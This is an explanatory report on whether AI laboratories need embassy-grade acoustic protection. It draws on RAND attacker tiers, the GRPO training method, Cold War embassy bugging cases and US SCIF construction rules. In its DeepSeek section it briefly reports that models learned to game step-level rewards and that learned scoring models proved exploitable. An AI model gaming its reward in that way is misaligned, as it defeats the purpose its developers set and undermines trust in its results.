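# Whether spoken research discussions at AI laboratories warrant embassy-grade acoustic protection

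## Why a conversation can carry a valuable research secret

Acoustic protection uses construction, masking noise, device bans and inspections to keep outsiders from overhearing or recording speech in a room. Governments use it for secret conversations, and they build and inspect to a stricter standard, here called "embassy-grade", where they expect a foreign intelligence service to plant microphones. The usual American form is the sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building that the US government has accredited for handling and discussing highly classified information. Since 2024, security researchers have debated whether AI laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, need something similar for conversations about their research.

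The threat considered here is a close-access operation, which is intelligence collection that requires a person or device at or near the target's premises. The classic example is a microphone in an office wall. These operations cost money and can fail publicly, so they make sense only if the conversations are valuable enough. That depends largely on what an AI researcher can reveal by speaking.

### Weights and insights

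An AI laboratory has two main kinds of technical secret, model weights and model architecture. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, concentrated on them partly because defenders have a fair chance of protecting them. The files run to terabytes, which makes their theft easier to notice or block. A model's architecture, the structure fixed before training begins, is far smaller and can leave the building "in the mind of an engineer".

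Architecture belongs to the other kind of secret, the algorithmic insight. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines an algorithmic insight as a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system's efficiency, performance or ease of deployment. The definition excludes weights, raw data and anything already known in the field. The report's examples range from ways of cleaning training data to techniques that make a trained model answer faster.

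Someone who steals a model's weights has a working model the same day. A stolen research insight must still be built into a model, which requires computing power, data and engineers, but a thief who has these can apply the insight to every later generation of models.

### Five tiers of attacker and defence

RAND's 2024 report also provided the scale used in much of this debate. It sorts attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and pairs each tier with a security level, from SL1 to SL5, meant to stop attackers in that tier.

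| Attacker | Typical case | Staff and time | Budget for one operation | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker taking an opportunity | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, industrial spy or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
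| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state service | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

OC3 includes insiders, people with legitimate access who pass information to someone not entitled to it. They have far less than a million dollars, but their access makes up for it. The hundred people in an OC4 operation include specialists in human intelligence and physical operations as well as hackers, so they have the skills to plant a device. RAND estimates that the top states can each run more than a hundred operations of this size every year. A system at SL1 to SL4 will "likely" thwart its attacker, but the standard for SL5 is weaker, requiring only that someone could plausibly claim the system does so in most cases. Brass-Gershovich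 and colleagues apply the same tiers to insights, as insight security levels ISL1 to ISL5.

### How much fits into speech

*Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) found that people reading aloud convey an average of 39.15 bits of information per second, with a standard deviation of 5.10. The study recorded 170 native speakers of 17 languages reading short texts, then multiplied their syllables per second by the average information in a syllable of their language. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019) explains one bit as guessing which of two possible syllables comes next. Fast languages such as Spanish convey less information per syllable than slow ones such as Vietnamese, so their overall rates are similar.

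At 39 bits per second, an hour of speech carries about 140,000 bits, or some 17 kilobytes. A real meeting conveys less, because the speakers in the study were reading prepared text and the researchers cut out every pause longer than 150 milliseconds. The measure also doesn't account for how well a listener can guess the next word from grammar and topic.

A model with one trillion weights, each stored in 8 bits, holds 8 trillion bits. At 39 bits per second, a person reading the file aloud without a break would need roughly 6,500 years. Storing each weight in 4 bits would halve that time. A microphone in a meeting room will therefore never collect a model's weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that listening is at most one step in a longer operation to steal weights, but they rank it much higher as a way to steal insights.

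### A technique in one sentence

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) shows how small an insight can be. The Chinese company DeepSeek published it in 2024 and then used it to train its reasoning model R1, but a laboratory might want to keep this kind of insight secret.

The method belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well. The training program needs a yardstick to tell whether a score is good for that particular question. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization, gets its yardstick by training a second model to predict scores, which costs memory and computation. GRPO does away with the second model. For each question the model writes a group of *G* answers, and the program compares each answer with the rest of its group. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the formula for the resulting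 "advantage" of answer *i*, where *r* stands for a score:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, r_2, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, r_2, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a mathematics problem, each scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If four are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If only one answer is correct, its advantage rises to about +3.9.

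A researcher could explain this across a table: "Sample several answers to each question, score each one, subtract the group's average score, divide by the standard deviation, and train toward the answers that come out positive." At the average rate Coupé and colleagues measured, the sentence takes about seven seconds to say and carries fewer than 300 bits.

A competent listener would learn from this that the second model is unnecessary, that each answer can be judged against the others in its group, and that a rival laboratory thinks the approach good enough to use. Had the speaker added the result, the listener would also know what to work on for the next few months. When DeepSeek used the method to train R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

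An eavesdropper would still lack much of what the training required. The current version of the DeepSeek paper lists the learning rate, 16 answers to each of 32 questions per training step, and a limit on answer length that doubled after step 8,200, when performance jumped. Another setting, the clip ratio, limits how far each update can move the model. Too low a value degrades the model, and too high a value can make training unstable. DeepSeek also had to design the scoring. It used fixed rules, such as checking a final answer or running code against tests, because models trained to do the scoring proved exploitable during large-scale training. The training also depended on the question sets, the software that runs it across many chips, and DeepSeek-V3, the large model it started from.

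A conversation can also reveal which approaches failed. *DeepSeek-R1* reports two, which *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises. The team tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning, but gave up because it was hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct, and because the model learned to game the reward. It also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations, and dropped it partly because the component that guides the search was hard to train. Someone who knows only the method that worked may spend months trying both.

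*DAPO* (March 2025), by a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, shows how much the missing details can matter. The team had the published formula and tried to match DeepSeek's result from the same starting model, but their first attempt scored 30 points on the AIME, against DeepSeek's 47. They complained that key details of the leading reasoning models were concealed, and set out to find them. After several changes, they scored 50, in half as many training steps as DeepSeek.

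The formula alone left a team of specialists well short, but nearly all the changes that closed the gap could also be explained aloud. The largest single gain, from 42 points to 50, came from discarding questions that the model answered correctly on every attempt or on none. The formula gives those attempts an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from them. Another change raised an upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28. People can easily convey settings, scoring rules and accounts of failure in conversation, but not data, code or the starting model. One overheard sentence gives an eavesdropper a lead, while a device that picked up a team's weekly meetings for half a year would supply most of the recipe. The eavesdropper would still have to provide the data, code and starting model.

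### What decides exposure and worth

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list six properties of an insight that matter for protecting it. Size matters because one person can remember a short idea. Access is the number of staff who must know the idea to do their jobs. Medium is where the idea exists, such as in code, documents, slides or someone's head, and it determines which collection methods can reach the idea. Observability is how much an outsider can work out from the product. Transferability and shelf life affect what a thief would gain. Transferability is how well the idea carries over to other models and tasks, and shelf life is the time before it becomes outdated or someone else finds it.

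GRPO would have been hard to protect as a secret by most of these criteria. It is tiny, everyone who works on the training code has to know it, and it suits any model whose answers a program can score. Only observability would have favoured the defender, because users of a finished model cannot easily see how the training program weighted its answers. By contrast, anyone could notice the general idea of a reasoning model once OpenAI released one in September 2024.

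Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how much information it contains. Participants in their expert workshop pointed out that the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry group working towards SL5, likewise said in the talk *Security* that algorithmic secrets are much harder to secure than weights, since they may come to a couple of lines of code.

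### What an insight is worth, and for how long

The best-known estimate of what such a secret is worth comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, recorded in March 2025, he said of algorithmic secrets that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He added that people were surely trying to steal them and might be succeeding. He gave no example or calculation, and he was asking for government help at the time, so the figure is an interested party's estimate. The order of magnitude is still believable. He also spoke of training runs approaching a billion dollars and more, and a method that cuts the cost of a billion-dollar run by a tenth saves $100 million the first time anyone uses it.

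There is evidence that a few compact ideas can be very valuable. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the gains in training efficiency of language models up to 2023 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Most individual improvements they tested saved less than half the computation. Two changes made up 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale: the move to the transformer, and a correction to the balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data. The correction, to increase both in equal proportion, fits in one sentence. These figures are extrapolated from very small models. The gains also grew with scale, so a thief with few chips would have got much less out of either idea than one with many. Researchers published both ideas openly.

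*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among the strongest models, computing power accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance. Company-specific know-how explained 14 to 18 percent of the differences across the whole sample. On this evidence, a state cannot reach the frontier by stealing techniques if it lacks the chips. But the study also found that technique matters much more below the frontier, where developers try to reach a given level with less computation. A country short of advanced chips is in that position, so it has more reason to seek these insights than the figures for the strongest models suggest. The data also stop in early 2025, when training methods like DeepSeek's were only beginning to spread.

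A secret's short useful life further reduces its value. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, close to a threefold gain each year. Amodei put the fall in cost at fourfold a year. If the whole field moves at that speed, a technique that saves a third of the computation puts its owner about four months ahead of the trend, and one that saves nine tenths about two years ahead. An operation that takes a year to set up would come too late for the smaller secret, though a microphone left in place would keep picking up later conversations.

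Rivals also work out such methods themselves, and some publish them. OpenAI did not reveal how it had trained its first reasoning model, but DeepSeek described a working method of its own about four months later. Less than two months after that, the ByteDance and Tsinghua team released its improved recipe, with code and data. GRPO itself soon needed correcting. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model gets almost always right or almost always wrong, and *OR Else* (2026) recounts how a successor, Dr. GRPO, corrected a bias in the original that could favour ever longer answers. If a spy had delivered the 2024 formula a year late, it would already have been out of date and free to download. But laboratories choose what to publish, and a listener also hears what they withhold, such as failures,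 plans, and ideas that work too well to share.

Protected rooms are therefore justified only if the answer to three questions is yes. The first is whether an outsider can collect intelligible speech from inside a laboratory, which depends on acoustics and tradecraft and can be judged partly from past bugging operations. The second is whether a state would bother, since an OC4 team with $10 million to spend can also bribe an employee, break into a chat server, hire a researcher away or wait for the paper, and it will compare the costs. The third is whether a protected room would change the outcome. The sentence about GRPO would still be in the code, in messages and in the memory of everyone on the team, so a room helps only to the extent that a spy who could no longer listen would find the other routes slower, more expensive or closed.

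## Hidden microphones in official rooms: Moscow and Dili

The US embassy in Moscow is the best-documented case of a foreign service listening inside guarded offices. Soviet intelligence placed microphones in American buildings there for decades, and the US government has declassified much of what it found. In May 1960 the US ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that the US had found more than 100 listening devices in its embassies and residences in the Soviet bloc.

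### The carved Great Seal

On 4 August 1945 Soviet schoolchildren gave the American ambassador, Averell Harriman, a wooden carving of the Great Seal of the United States. It later hung in Spaso House, the ambassador's residence, and contained a microphone with no battery or wires.

*Cold War* (2021), an exhibit note from the US National Security Agency, outlines how the device worked. It was a small metal chamber with a thin diaphragm that moved when someone spoke. A chamber like this resonates with radio waves of a particular frequency, much as a bottle sounds one note when someone blows across its neck. Soviet operators in a van outside beamed radio waves at the room, and the device reflected some of them. The moving diaphragm slightly changed the chamber's resonance and therefore the reflected waves, and a receiver could turn those changes back into speech. Because all the energy came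 from the van, the device gave out no signal when the operators switched off the beam, and it was then almost impossible to detect.

The Americans occupied Spaso House, but the Soviet authorities controlled the work done on it. George Kennan, a later ambassador, recalled that Soviet workers had redecorated the house with no American supervisor present, according to *Introduction to 'Embassy Moscow'* (Hyde, 1990), a statement to Congress by the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee. Nobody knows when the listening began. The State Department's best estimate, according to the NSA's *"The Thing" and I*, is that the device arrived just before a new ambassador did in 1949, so it would have collected for about three years. The hollow in the carving was larger than the device needed, so it may have held an earlier model. The public record does not show what Soviet intelligence learned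 from the device.

Finding the device took two attempts. In autumn 1951 an American signals officer, acting on a tip, picked up a conversation from the ambassador's office in the embassy. His assistant walked around the office announcing which corner he was in, and the signal quickly disappeared. Searchers took the room apart and found nothing. A metal detector sweep of the carving that year also missed the device. In September 1952 Joseph Bezjian, a State Department security officer, moved into Spaso House posing as a guest. Ambassador Kennan dictated a fake classified memo in the library while Bezjian listened with a radio receiver in the attic. Bezjian heard Kennan's voice and traced the signal to the carving. The Naval Research Laboratory then took six weeks to work out how the device worked and build equipment to detect others.

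### Microphones behind the radiators

In 1953 the US embassy in Moscow moved into a converted apartment building. Soviet workers had renovated it behind tarpaulins and kept American officials off the site. Bannerman's 1964 *Preliminary Damage Assessment of the Technical Surveillance Penetration of the U.S. Embassy*, written for the board that coordinated US intelligence, attributed the bugging to "complete Soviet control" of the building during this work. The microphones remained in place until 1964, so they may have run for eleven years.

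In February 1964, Yuriy Nosenko, a defector from the KGB, the Soviet security service, told the Americans which offices to search in their Moscow embassy. According to *Spies, Leaks, Bugs, and Diplomats*, an official State Department history, two security officers spent ten days demolishing the military attaché's office, ripping up the floor and taking a jackhammer to the walls. They found nothing until they cut away a radiator and saw a hole about five millimetres wide, which led to a microphone a foot inside the wall. The history's text gives a total of 52 microphones in the embassy, but one of its captions gives 64.

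Searchers found 54 more microphones in the new embassy in Warsaw, 37 of them behind radiators. The other 17 belonged to a separate network behind a baseboard. One searcher later suspected that this second network was a decoy, meant to persuade the Americans to stop looking.

The State Department's *Estimate of Damage to U.S. Foreign Policy Interests* (1964) reported that the Soviets had for years been able to read most, if not all, of the telegrams between Washington and Moscow. Yet a review of twelve years of crises and negotiations found hardly any harm. The one exception was a May 1953 cable about American plans to resume fighting in Korea if talks failed, which may have led Moscow to accept an armistice.

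The State Department explained that the Soviets valued the source more than any single message and avoided acting in ways that might expose it. They still gained background knowledge, such as how American policy was made and which diplomats' arguments carried weight. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, nearly gave the operation away when he told the American ambassador that he had read the ambassador's message opposing a sale of steel pipe.

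A laboratory would probably get less warning of a hidden microphone than the embassy did. A negotiator who uses an overheard instruction may reveal the eavesdropping, but a state can use a stolen training method in its own data centres, where outsiders won't see it. Even if the method became public, it could pass for the state's own discovery.

### Rooms within rooms

The Americans had already begun building protected rooms inside their embassies. Security engineers installed the first acoustic conference room in Moscow in 1960 and two more in 1962 and 1963. Diplomats called them "bubbles". Each was a clear box of plastic and aluminium, 12 feet wide and 15 or 20 feet long, with a five-inch gap between its inner and outer walls. Before putting one up, the engineers emptied an existing room and searched it for devices. After the finds of 1964, the State Department sped up installation at all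 its major and sensitive posts.

The soundproof rooms seem to have worked reasonably well. Jerome Wiesner, formerly President Kennedy's science adviser, inspected the embassy in June 1964. In his memorandum, *Bugging of the U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (White House, 1964), he wrote that the rooms appeared secure. They had no electrical shielding, but they were deep inside the building and always guarded. He was less confident about everything else, and saw no convincing reason to think that searchers had found every microphone. He recommended X-raying the walls of any room used for confidential talks and playing masking sounds directly into them.

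In 1969, the second-ranking diplomat at the embassy in Bucharest unknowingly carried a microphone into one of these rooms. He had given his shoes to his butler to have them altered, and someone had hidden a transmitter in a heel. A security officer monitoring the room from elsewhere in the building heard the meeting and raised the alarm. The walls had worked as intended, but nobody had checked what the people inside were wearing. Phones and laptops create the same problem today because they have built-in microphones.

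A protected room also helps only if people use it. Hyde (1990), in *Embassy Moscow*, argued that staff could not realistically keep every mention of secret work inside special rooms, which were often uninviting and inconvenient. He wanted the whole building secured. His objection is stronger for researchers, who also discuss their work at their desks and over lunch.

The State Department also took on US Navy construction engineers, known as Seabees, to watch building work. Marine guards could stop an intruder, but they were not trained to recognise when a plumber or carpenter was doing unnecessary work.

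### The chancery that diplomats could not use

The largest operation targeted a new chancery, the main office building of an embassy. A 1972 agreement let the Soviets supply the materials and build the structure, and work began in 1979. This time the Americans expected an attack and believed they could find and disable any devices. A KGB defector, Victor Sheymov, warned them in 1980 that the devices would be inside the concrete and steel. Independent evidence followed in 1982, but the Americans did not halt construction until August 1985.

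The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987) explained how the Soviets had gained access. Soviet factories cast concrete parts away from the site, with no American present. On site, 20 to 30 Seabees watched 600 to 800 Soviet labourers. American blueprints identified almost every office by name, so the builders knew where the secret work would take place. The Soviets took far more care over their own new embassy in Washington. They used about 30 people to supervise an average of 100 American workers, and accepted only concrete poured on site.

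The committee found devices throughout the structure and doubted that anyone could make the building safe. It recommended demolition, although the government had already spent $23 million of the chancery's $65 million budget. American diplomats never moved into the bugged offices, so the Soviets overheard little or no secret conversation there, but the bugging deprived the United States of a secure chancery for more than a decade.

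Repairing the damage cost far more than the original building. In 1990 Hyde listed estimates from $202 million for replacing the top three floors to about $350 million for finishing the building and adding a secure annex. The government had also spent $35 million renovating the old embassy, but cost overruns cut the money for items such as secure conference rooms.

In December 1991 the head of the KGB gave the American ambassador plans showing how the embassy was bugged, along with a case of devices (*Cleaning the Bug House*, *Air & Space Forces Magazine*, 2012). According to U.S. Embassy Moscow's *About the Embassy*, Congress still appropriated $240 million in fiscal years 1992 and 1993 to rebuild the embassy. Contractors with top-secret clearance removed the upper storeys and built four new floors and a penthouse, and the building was ready for use in May 2000.

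### The cabinet room in Dili

The Soviet Union bugged the embassy of a rival, the United States, in Moscow. According to a former Australian intelligence officer, Australia bugged the government of a friendly neighbour, Timor-Leste, in Dili in 2004 to gain an advantage in negotiations over oil and gas.

Timor-Leste had become independent in 2002 and was negotiating with Australia over the seabed between them, including the large Greater Sunrise gas field. The former officer, known publicly as Witness K, said that a team from the Australian Secret Intelligence Service (ASIS) entered government offices in Dili under cover of an Australian aid project to renovate them, and hid microphones in the cabinet room. Timor-Leste controlled the building but had accepted Australia's help with the renovation.

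Timor-Leste alleged that the microphones let Australia hear Timorese ministers privately discussing the negotiations. Neither government has published what the devices picked up or how long they worked. In 2006 the two countries signed a treaty that split the government revenue from Greater Sunrise equally and put off settling a permanent sea boundary for 50 years.

The operation became known through Witness K, who took his concerns to a Canberra lawyer, Bernard Collaery. In 2013 Timor-Leste began arbitration in The Hague, arguing that the spying made the treaty invalid. That December Australian security officers searched Collaery's office and Witness K's home and seized documents. Timor-Leste challenged the seizure at the International Court of Justice, which in March 2014 ordered Australia to keep the material sealed and not to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers.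 Australia returned the documents in 2015.

The 2006 treaty ended in 2017. A new one, signed in 2018, set a permanent boundary and gave Timor-Leste 70 or 80 percent of the Greater Sunrise revenue, depending on where the gas is processed. Australian prosecutors charged Witness K and Collaery that year. Witness K pleaded guilty in 2021 to conspiring to reveal ASIS information and received a three-month suspended sentence. The government dropped the case against Collaery in 2022.

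The searches, the court order and the prosecutions are on the official record, but Australia has never confirmed or denied the bugging. The evidence for the microphones and the aid-project cover is Witness K's account, which his lawyer, the Timorese government and journalists passed on. The prosecution makes that account more credible, because the charge concerned genuine ASIS information, but it does not confirm the details.

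### A leased office in San Francisco or London

In Moscow the Soviet government supplied the builders and controlled the police, so it could run listening posts from an apartment building across the street without fear of arrest. A foreign service working against a laboratory in San Francisco or London has neither advantage. It would have to recruit a tradesman or get its own people hired, and its officers would risk prison or expulsion. It could not realistically fill a whole building with devices, as the Soviets did.

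A host government has advantages in bugging foreign buildings on its soil, and the United States has used them. The *Los Angeles Times* (1987) reported an architect's account of American attempts in 1979 to bug apartments at the new Soviet embassy complex in Washington. The Soviets responded by X-raying the steel for their chancery before putting it up. A laboratory that opened an office in a country whose intelligence service wanted its research would be closer to the position of the diplomats in Moscow.

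But an intelligence service can bug a single room without controlling the city. In December 1999 the FBI arrested Stanislav Gusev, a Russian diplomat, outside the State Department in Washington. He had been receiving signals from a device hidden in the wall moulding of a conference room. The *Los Angeles Times* covered the case in *The Spying Game Returns With an Old-Fashioned Bug*. The Russians had got the device into a guarded government building in a hostile capital, but someone had to come close enough to listen, and the FBI noticed him.

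A leased office is easier to enter than the State Department. It may have strangers on the other side of a wall, floor or ceiling, and the landlord often chooses the cleaners and maintenance firms. Shared walls were a problem even for embassies. In Prague in 1956, American searchers found a partly installed network of microphones whose installers had apparently entered from the adjacent building through a false brick door. Listening devices can also arrive in deliveries. In 1984 the Americans discovered that typewriters shipped to their Moscow embassy without protection had been transmitting for years.

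Hyde reported that microphones removed from the American consulate in Leningrad still worked well after apparently being there for decades. A microphone placed during an office renovation could last as long if it had power and nobody found it.

A routine search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that nobody is listening to a laboratory's offices. In Moscow, a tip prompted the first hunt for a transmitter and defectors exposed the later operations, while a former officer revealed the one in Dili. The more likely threat to a laboratory is one or two devices brought in by a contractor, a visitor or a delivery, so controlling who and what enters a meeting room matters at least as much as the thickness of its walls.

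## The US standard for rooms where secrets are spoken

The State Department developed its soundproof rooms for embassies. American intelligence agencies now share a general standard, Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), which the Director of National Intelligence signed in May 2010. Under the directive, titled *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (ODNI, 2010), staff may store, use or discuss sensitive compartmented information (SCI) only inside an accredited facility, known as a SCIF. SCI is intelligence so sensitive that even people with a high clearance need separate approval to see it.

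The building rules are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), version 1.5.1. Only three of its more than one hundred pages deal with acoustic protection. The acoustic rules are meant to stop people outside from accidentally overhearing classified talk and are "not intended to protect against deliberate technical interception". Protection against a spy with equipment has to come from the rules on builders, devices, visitors and searches. A laboratory that copied only the acoustic chapter would therefore be protected against accidental overhearing, but not necessarily against a foreign intelligence service.

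### How much sound a wall must stop

Acousticians rate walls, doors and windows by sound transmission class (STC), which is roughly the number of decibels by which they reduce the sound of speech passing through. The decibel scale is logarithmic, so a drop of 10 decibels leaves a tenth of the sound energy and a drop of 50 leaves a hundred-thousandth.

The specification has two levels. Sound Group 3 requires STC 45 or better, so someone outside may faintly hear loud speech but cannot understand it. Sound Group 4 requires STC 50 or better, so even brass music or a radio at full volume is faint or inaudible. Every SCIF used for discussion must reach Group 3, and rooms with amplified speech, such as conference centres and videoconference rooms, must reach Group 4. *An overview of what's required for the construction*, a page by the SCIF builder Adamo Security, also counts speakerphones as amplified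 sound. A laboratory whose researchers join meetings by video would therefore need Group 4.

Suppose two researchers are talking at 65 decibels, and the corridor outside has a background level of 30 decibels. Behind an STC 50 wall their speech arrives at about 15 decibels, far enough below the background that a passer-by hears nothing. Behind an STC 35 wall, about what a basic office partition achieves, it arrives at about 30 decibels, level with the background, and the passer-by may catch some words. The same subtraction works for louder sounds:

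| Sound in the room | Level behind STC 35 | Level behind STC 45 | Level behind STC 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, 65 dB | 30 dB | 20 dB | 15 dB |
| Loud voice, 75 dB | 40 dB | 30 dB | 25 dB |
| Loudspeaker, 80 dB | 45 dB | 35 dB | 30 dB |

Heard from the corridor, a video call at 80 decibels would be louder than the background noise through an STC 45 wall, but only equal to it through an STC 50 wall.

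These figures are approximate. To rate a wall, a test laboratory measures how much sound it blocks in 16 frequency bands between 125 and 4,000 hertz, fits a standard curve to the results and reads off a single value, the STC. Two walls with the same STC can therefore differ in how well they block a deep voice, and the rating excludes sound below 125 hertz. Most walls block high frequencies better than low ones, which helps keep conversations private, because many consonants are high-pitched and speech is hard to follow without them.

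The room next door also matters. If $L_1$ is the level in the meeting room, $TL$ the reduction by the wall, $S$ the area of the shared wall and $A$ the sound absorption of the room next door (both in square metres), then the level next door is

$$L_2 = L_1 - TL + 10\log_{10}\frac{S}{A}$$

With a 20-square-metre wall and 10 square metres of absorption, the last term adds 3 decibels. An emptier room absorbs less sound, so the speech would be even louder.

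The example also assumes a human listener. A sensitive microphone and noise-removal software may recover speech that a passer-by could not make out.

### Doors, ducts and gaps

The suggested wall is ordinary construction, with three layers of five-eighths-inch gypsum board on metal or wooden studs and sound-absorbing fill between the studs. Builders stagger the seams of the two inner layers, seal the top and bottom edges, and finish the wall from the true floor to the true ceiling. Many office partitions stop at the suspended ceiling, which lets voices carry over the top. The room's floor and ceiling must meet the same acoustic standard as the walls.

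Openings can remove most of a wall's sound insulation. If a 20-square-metre wall rated STC 50 contains a two-square-metre door rated STC 30, the whole wall performs at about 40. A one-centimetre gap under a door 90 centimetres wide lowers the figure to about 33, even if the door itself is rated STC 50. With that gap, the researchers' conversation would reach the corridor at about 32 decibels, just above the background noise.

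The specification requires doors to meet the same acoustic standard as walls. They must close automatically, and wooden ones must be solid and 1¾ inches thick. Where practical, a vestibule should separate the room from the corridor. Electrical sockets and cables go on the surface of the wall because a box set into it removes board and displaces insulation, as Adamo Security explains. Pipes and cables that serve other parts of the building may not cross the room without special approval, and builders must fill and cap any spare conduit.

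Air ducts need as much acoustic protection as the rest of the room. The specification illustrates a lined duct with bends, so that sound has no straight path out. Large ducts also need bars or grilles to keep people from climbing through. The specification discourages windows, especially on the ground floor. Any windows must stay shut and prevent people outside from seeing in or overhearing.

If normal construction cannot reach the required rating, builders may use heavier materials, keep outsiders at a distance with a fence, or add masking noise. For masking, they put loudspeakers, or devices that make a surface vibrate, near the doors, windows, ducts and shared walls where speech could escape. The noise must be louder than the conversation. An installer listens from outside, raises the volume until the words are unintelligible, and fixes it there.

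An eavesdropper could use the masking equipment to listen to the room, so the specification restricts it. The noise generator must stay inside the room and contain no radio receiver. Installers must disable any recording function, and a computer that plays the noise must not have a network connection.

Trained testers then check the finished room. They close all the doors, place a loudspeaker six feet from the wall and four feet above the floor, and play sound at the level of loud or very loud speech. They measure at several points along the walls and at every opening. They can instead measure the noise isolation class (NIC), which is the reduction between two real rooms, including any leaks. The pass marks are NIC 40 for Group 3 and NIC 45 for Group 4, five points below the STC ratings. In a Group 4 room that barely passes, the researchers' conversation would reach the corridor at about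 20 decibels instead of 15.

### Phones, visitors and builders

Even perfect soundproofing can't stop a phone inside the room from recording or transmitting speech. The specification sorts portable devices by risk. Low-risk devices, such as calculators, can neither record nor transmit. Medium-risk devices have microphones or other recording features that a technician can physically disable. High-risk devices include smartphones, audio recorders and anything with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth.

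The accrediting official, who approves the room for the government, may admit a device after a risk assessment, but only once any medium or high risk has been reduced to low. The owner must also agree that the government may seize and examine the device. The specification therefore does not ban phones outright, but people usually leave them outside. In the Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area*, Isaac Fisher, a facilities security manager at Honeywell Aerospace, lists the absence of personal devices among the few visible signs of a secure area.

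Staff may not bring personal devices into a SCIF abroad. If someone takes a device out of the United States and leaves it unattended, it is permanently barred from SCIFs. That rule would burden researchers who travel with their work laptops.

The standard also covers equipment inside the room. Telephones must not transmit sound while on the hook, and ordinary outside lines may not have speakerphones unless the official grants an exception. Staff must disconnect cameras used for unclassified video calls when the cameras are not in use. An emergency intercom must alert the people inside before it can transmit their voices out of the room.

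Visitors must sign a log and show government identification, and a cleared escort must watch anyone without clearance throughout the visit. A light or sign warns the people inside that an uncleared visitor is present. Guards may search visitors, staff and their belongings, but the specification does not require a search at every entry. A transmitter in a shoe heel, like the one in Bucharest, could still get past the guards.

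The accrediting official must approve a plan for keeping the site secure before anyone hires a contractor. The plan may include identity checks, random searches and vehicle inspections. Designers and builders should be American companies using citizens or permanent residents. If these companies employ anyone else, the official must reduce the risk. The Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023) also tells planners to use labels such as "Restricted Area" on construction drawings instead of marking SCIFs. The designers of the Moscow chancery had not taken this precaution.

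### Sweeps and radio shielding

Technical surveillance countermeasures, commonly called bug sweeps, are inspections for hidden microphones, cameras and transmitters. The specification does not generally require a sweep before a room in the United States opens. Only teams that a government agency sets up or sponsors may sweep a SCIF. A company with unaccredited rooms would have to hire a commercial team. A clean result from either kind of team covers only the day of the search.

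Radio shielding is also required only when a government specialist decides that a room needs it, based mainly on whether signals from the room's electronic equipment could escape into areas outside the agency's control. The government calls the study and prevention of such stray signals TEMPEST. A common form of shielding is a layer of foil inside the wall. Shielding can also weaken the signal from a phone or a hidden transmitter, but it has no effect on a recorder that stores speech until someone collects it.

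Agencies require different amounts of shielding. NAVFAC Far East (2024), part of the US Navy's construction organisation, lists a January 2023 directive that made radio countermeasures mandatory for all new Navy SCIFs. In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* says other rooms may need only physical barriers, and warns that ICD 705 is not intended to meet the National Security Agency's separate shielding standard, NSA 94-106. Fisher describes a properly built SCIF as a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio waves, and as immune to even the most sophisticated eavesdropping, but Version 1.5.1 supports neither claim.

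### What makes a room embassy-grade

For rooms abroad, the specification uses a classified State Department list that rates the technical spying threat in each location. The strictest rules apply to Category I, which covers highly vulnerable buildings in places where the threat is high or critical.

Rooms under an ambassador's authority must also meet the standards of the Overseas Security Policy Board. Where those standards conflict with the specification, the stricter rule applies. A 1987 law, passed the same year as the Senate committee's report on the Moscow chancery, bars construction until the State Department has certified the security arrangements.

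| | Typical SCIF in the United States | Embassy SCIF in Category I |
|---|---|---|
| Sound rating | STC 45, or 50 for amplified speech | The same |
| Walls | Gypsum board, with metal mesh or plywood in some rooms | Metal mesh or plywood reinforcement in every room |
| Workers | US citizens or permanent residents | US citizens, with security clearances for finishing work |
| Supervision | Regular inspections by a site security manager | Cleared American guards, plus trained technicians who watch uncleared workers |
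| Materials | No general rule on secure shipping | Inspection, or secure purchase and shipping, followed by guarded storage |
| TEMPEST protection | Where a specialist calls for it | Part of the original design |
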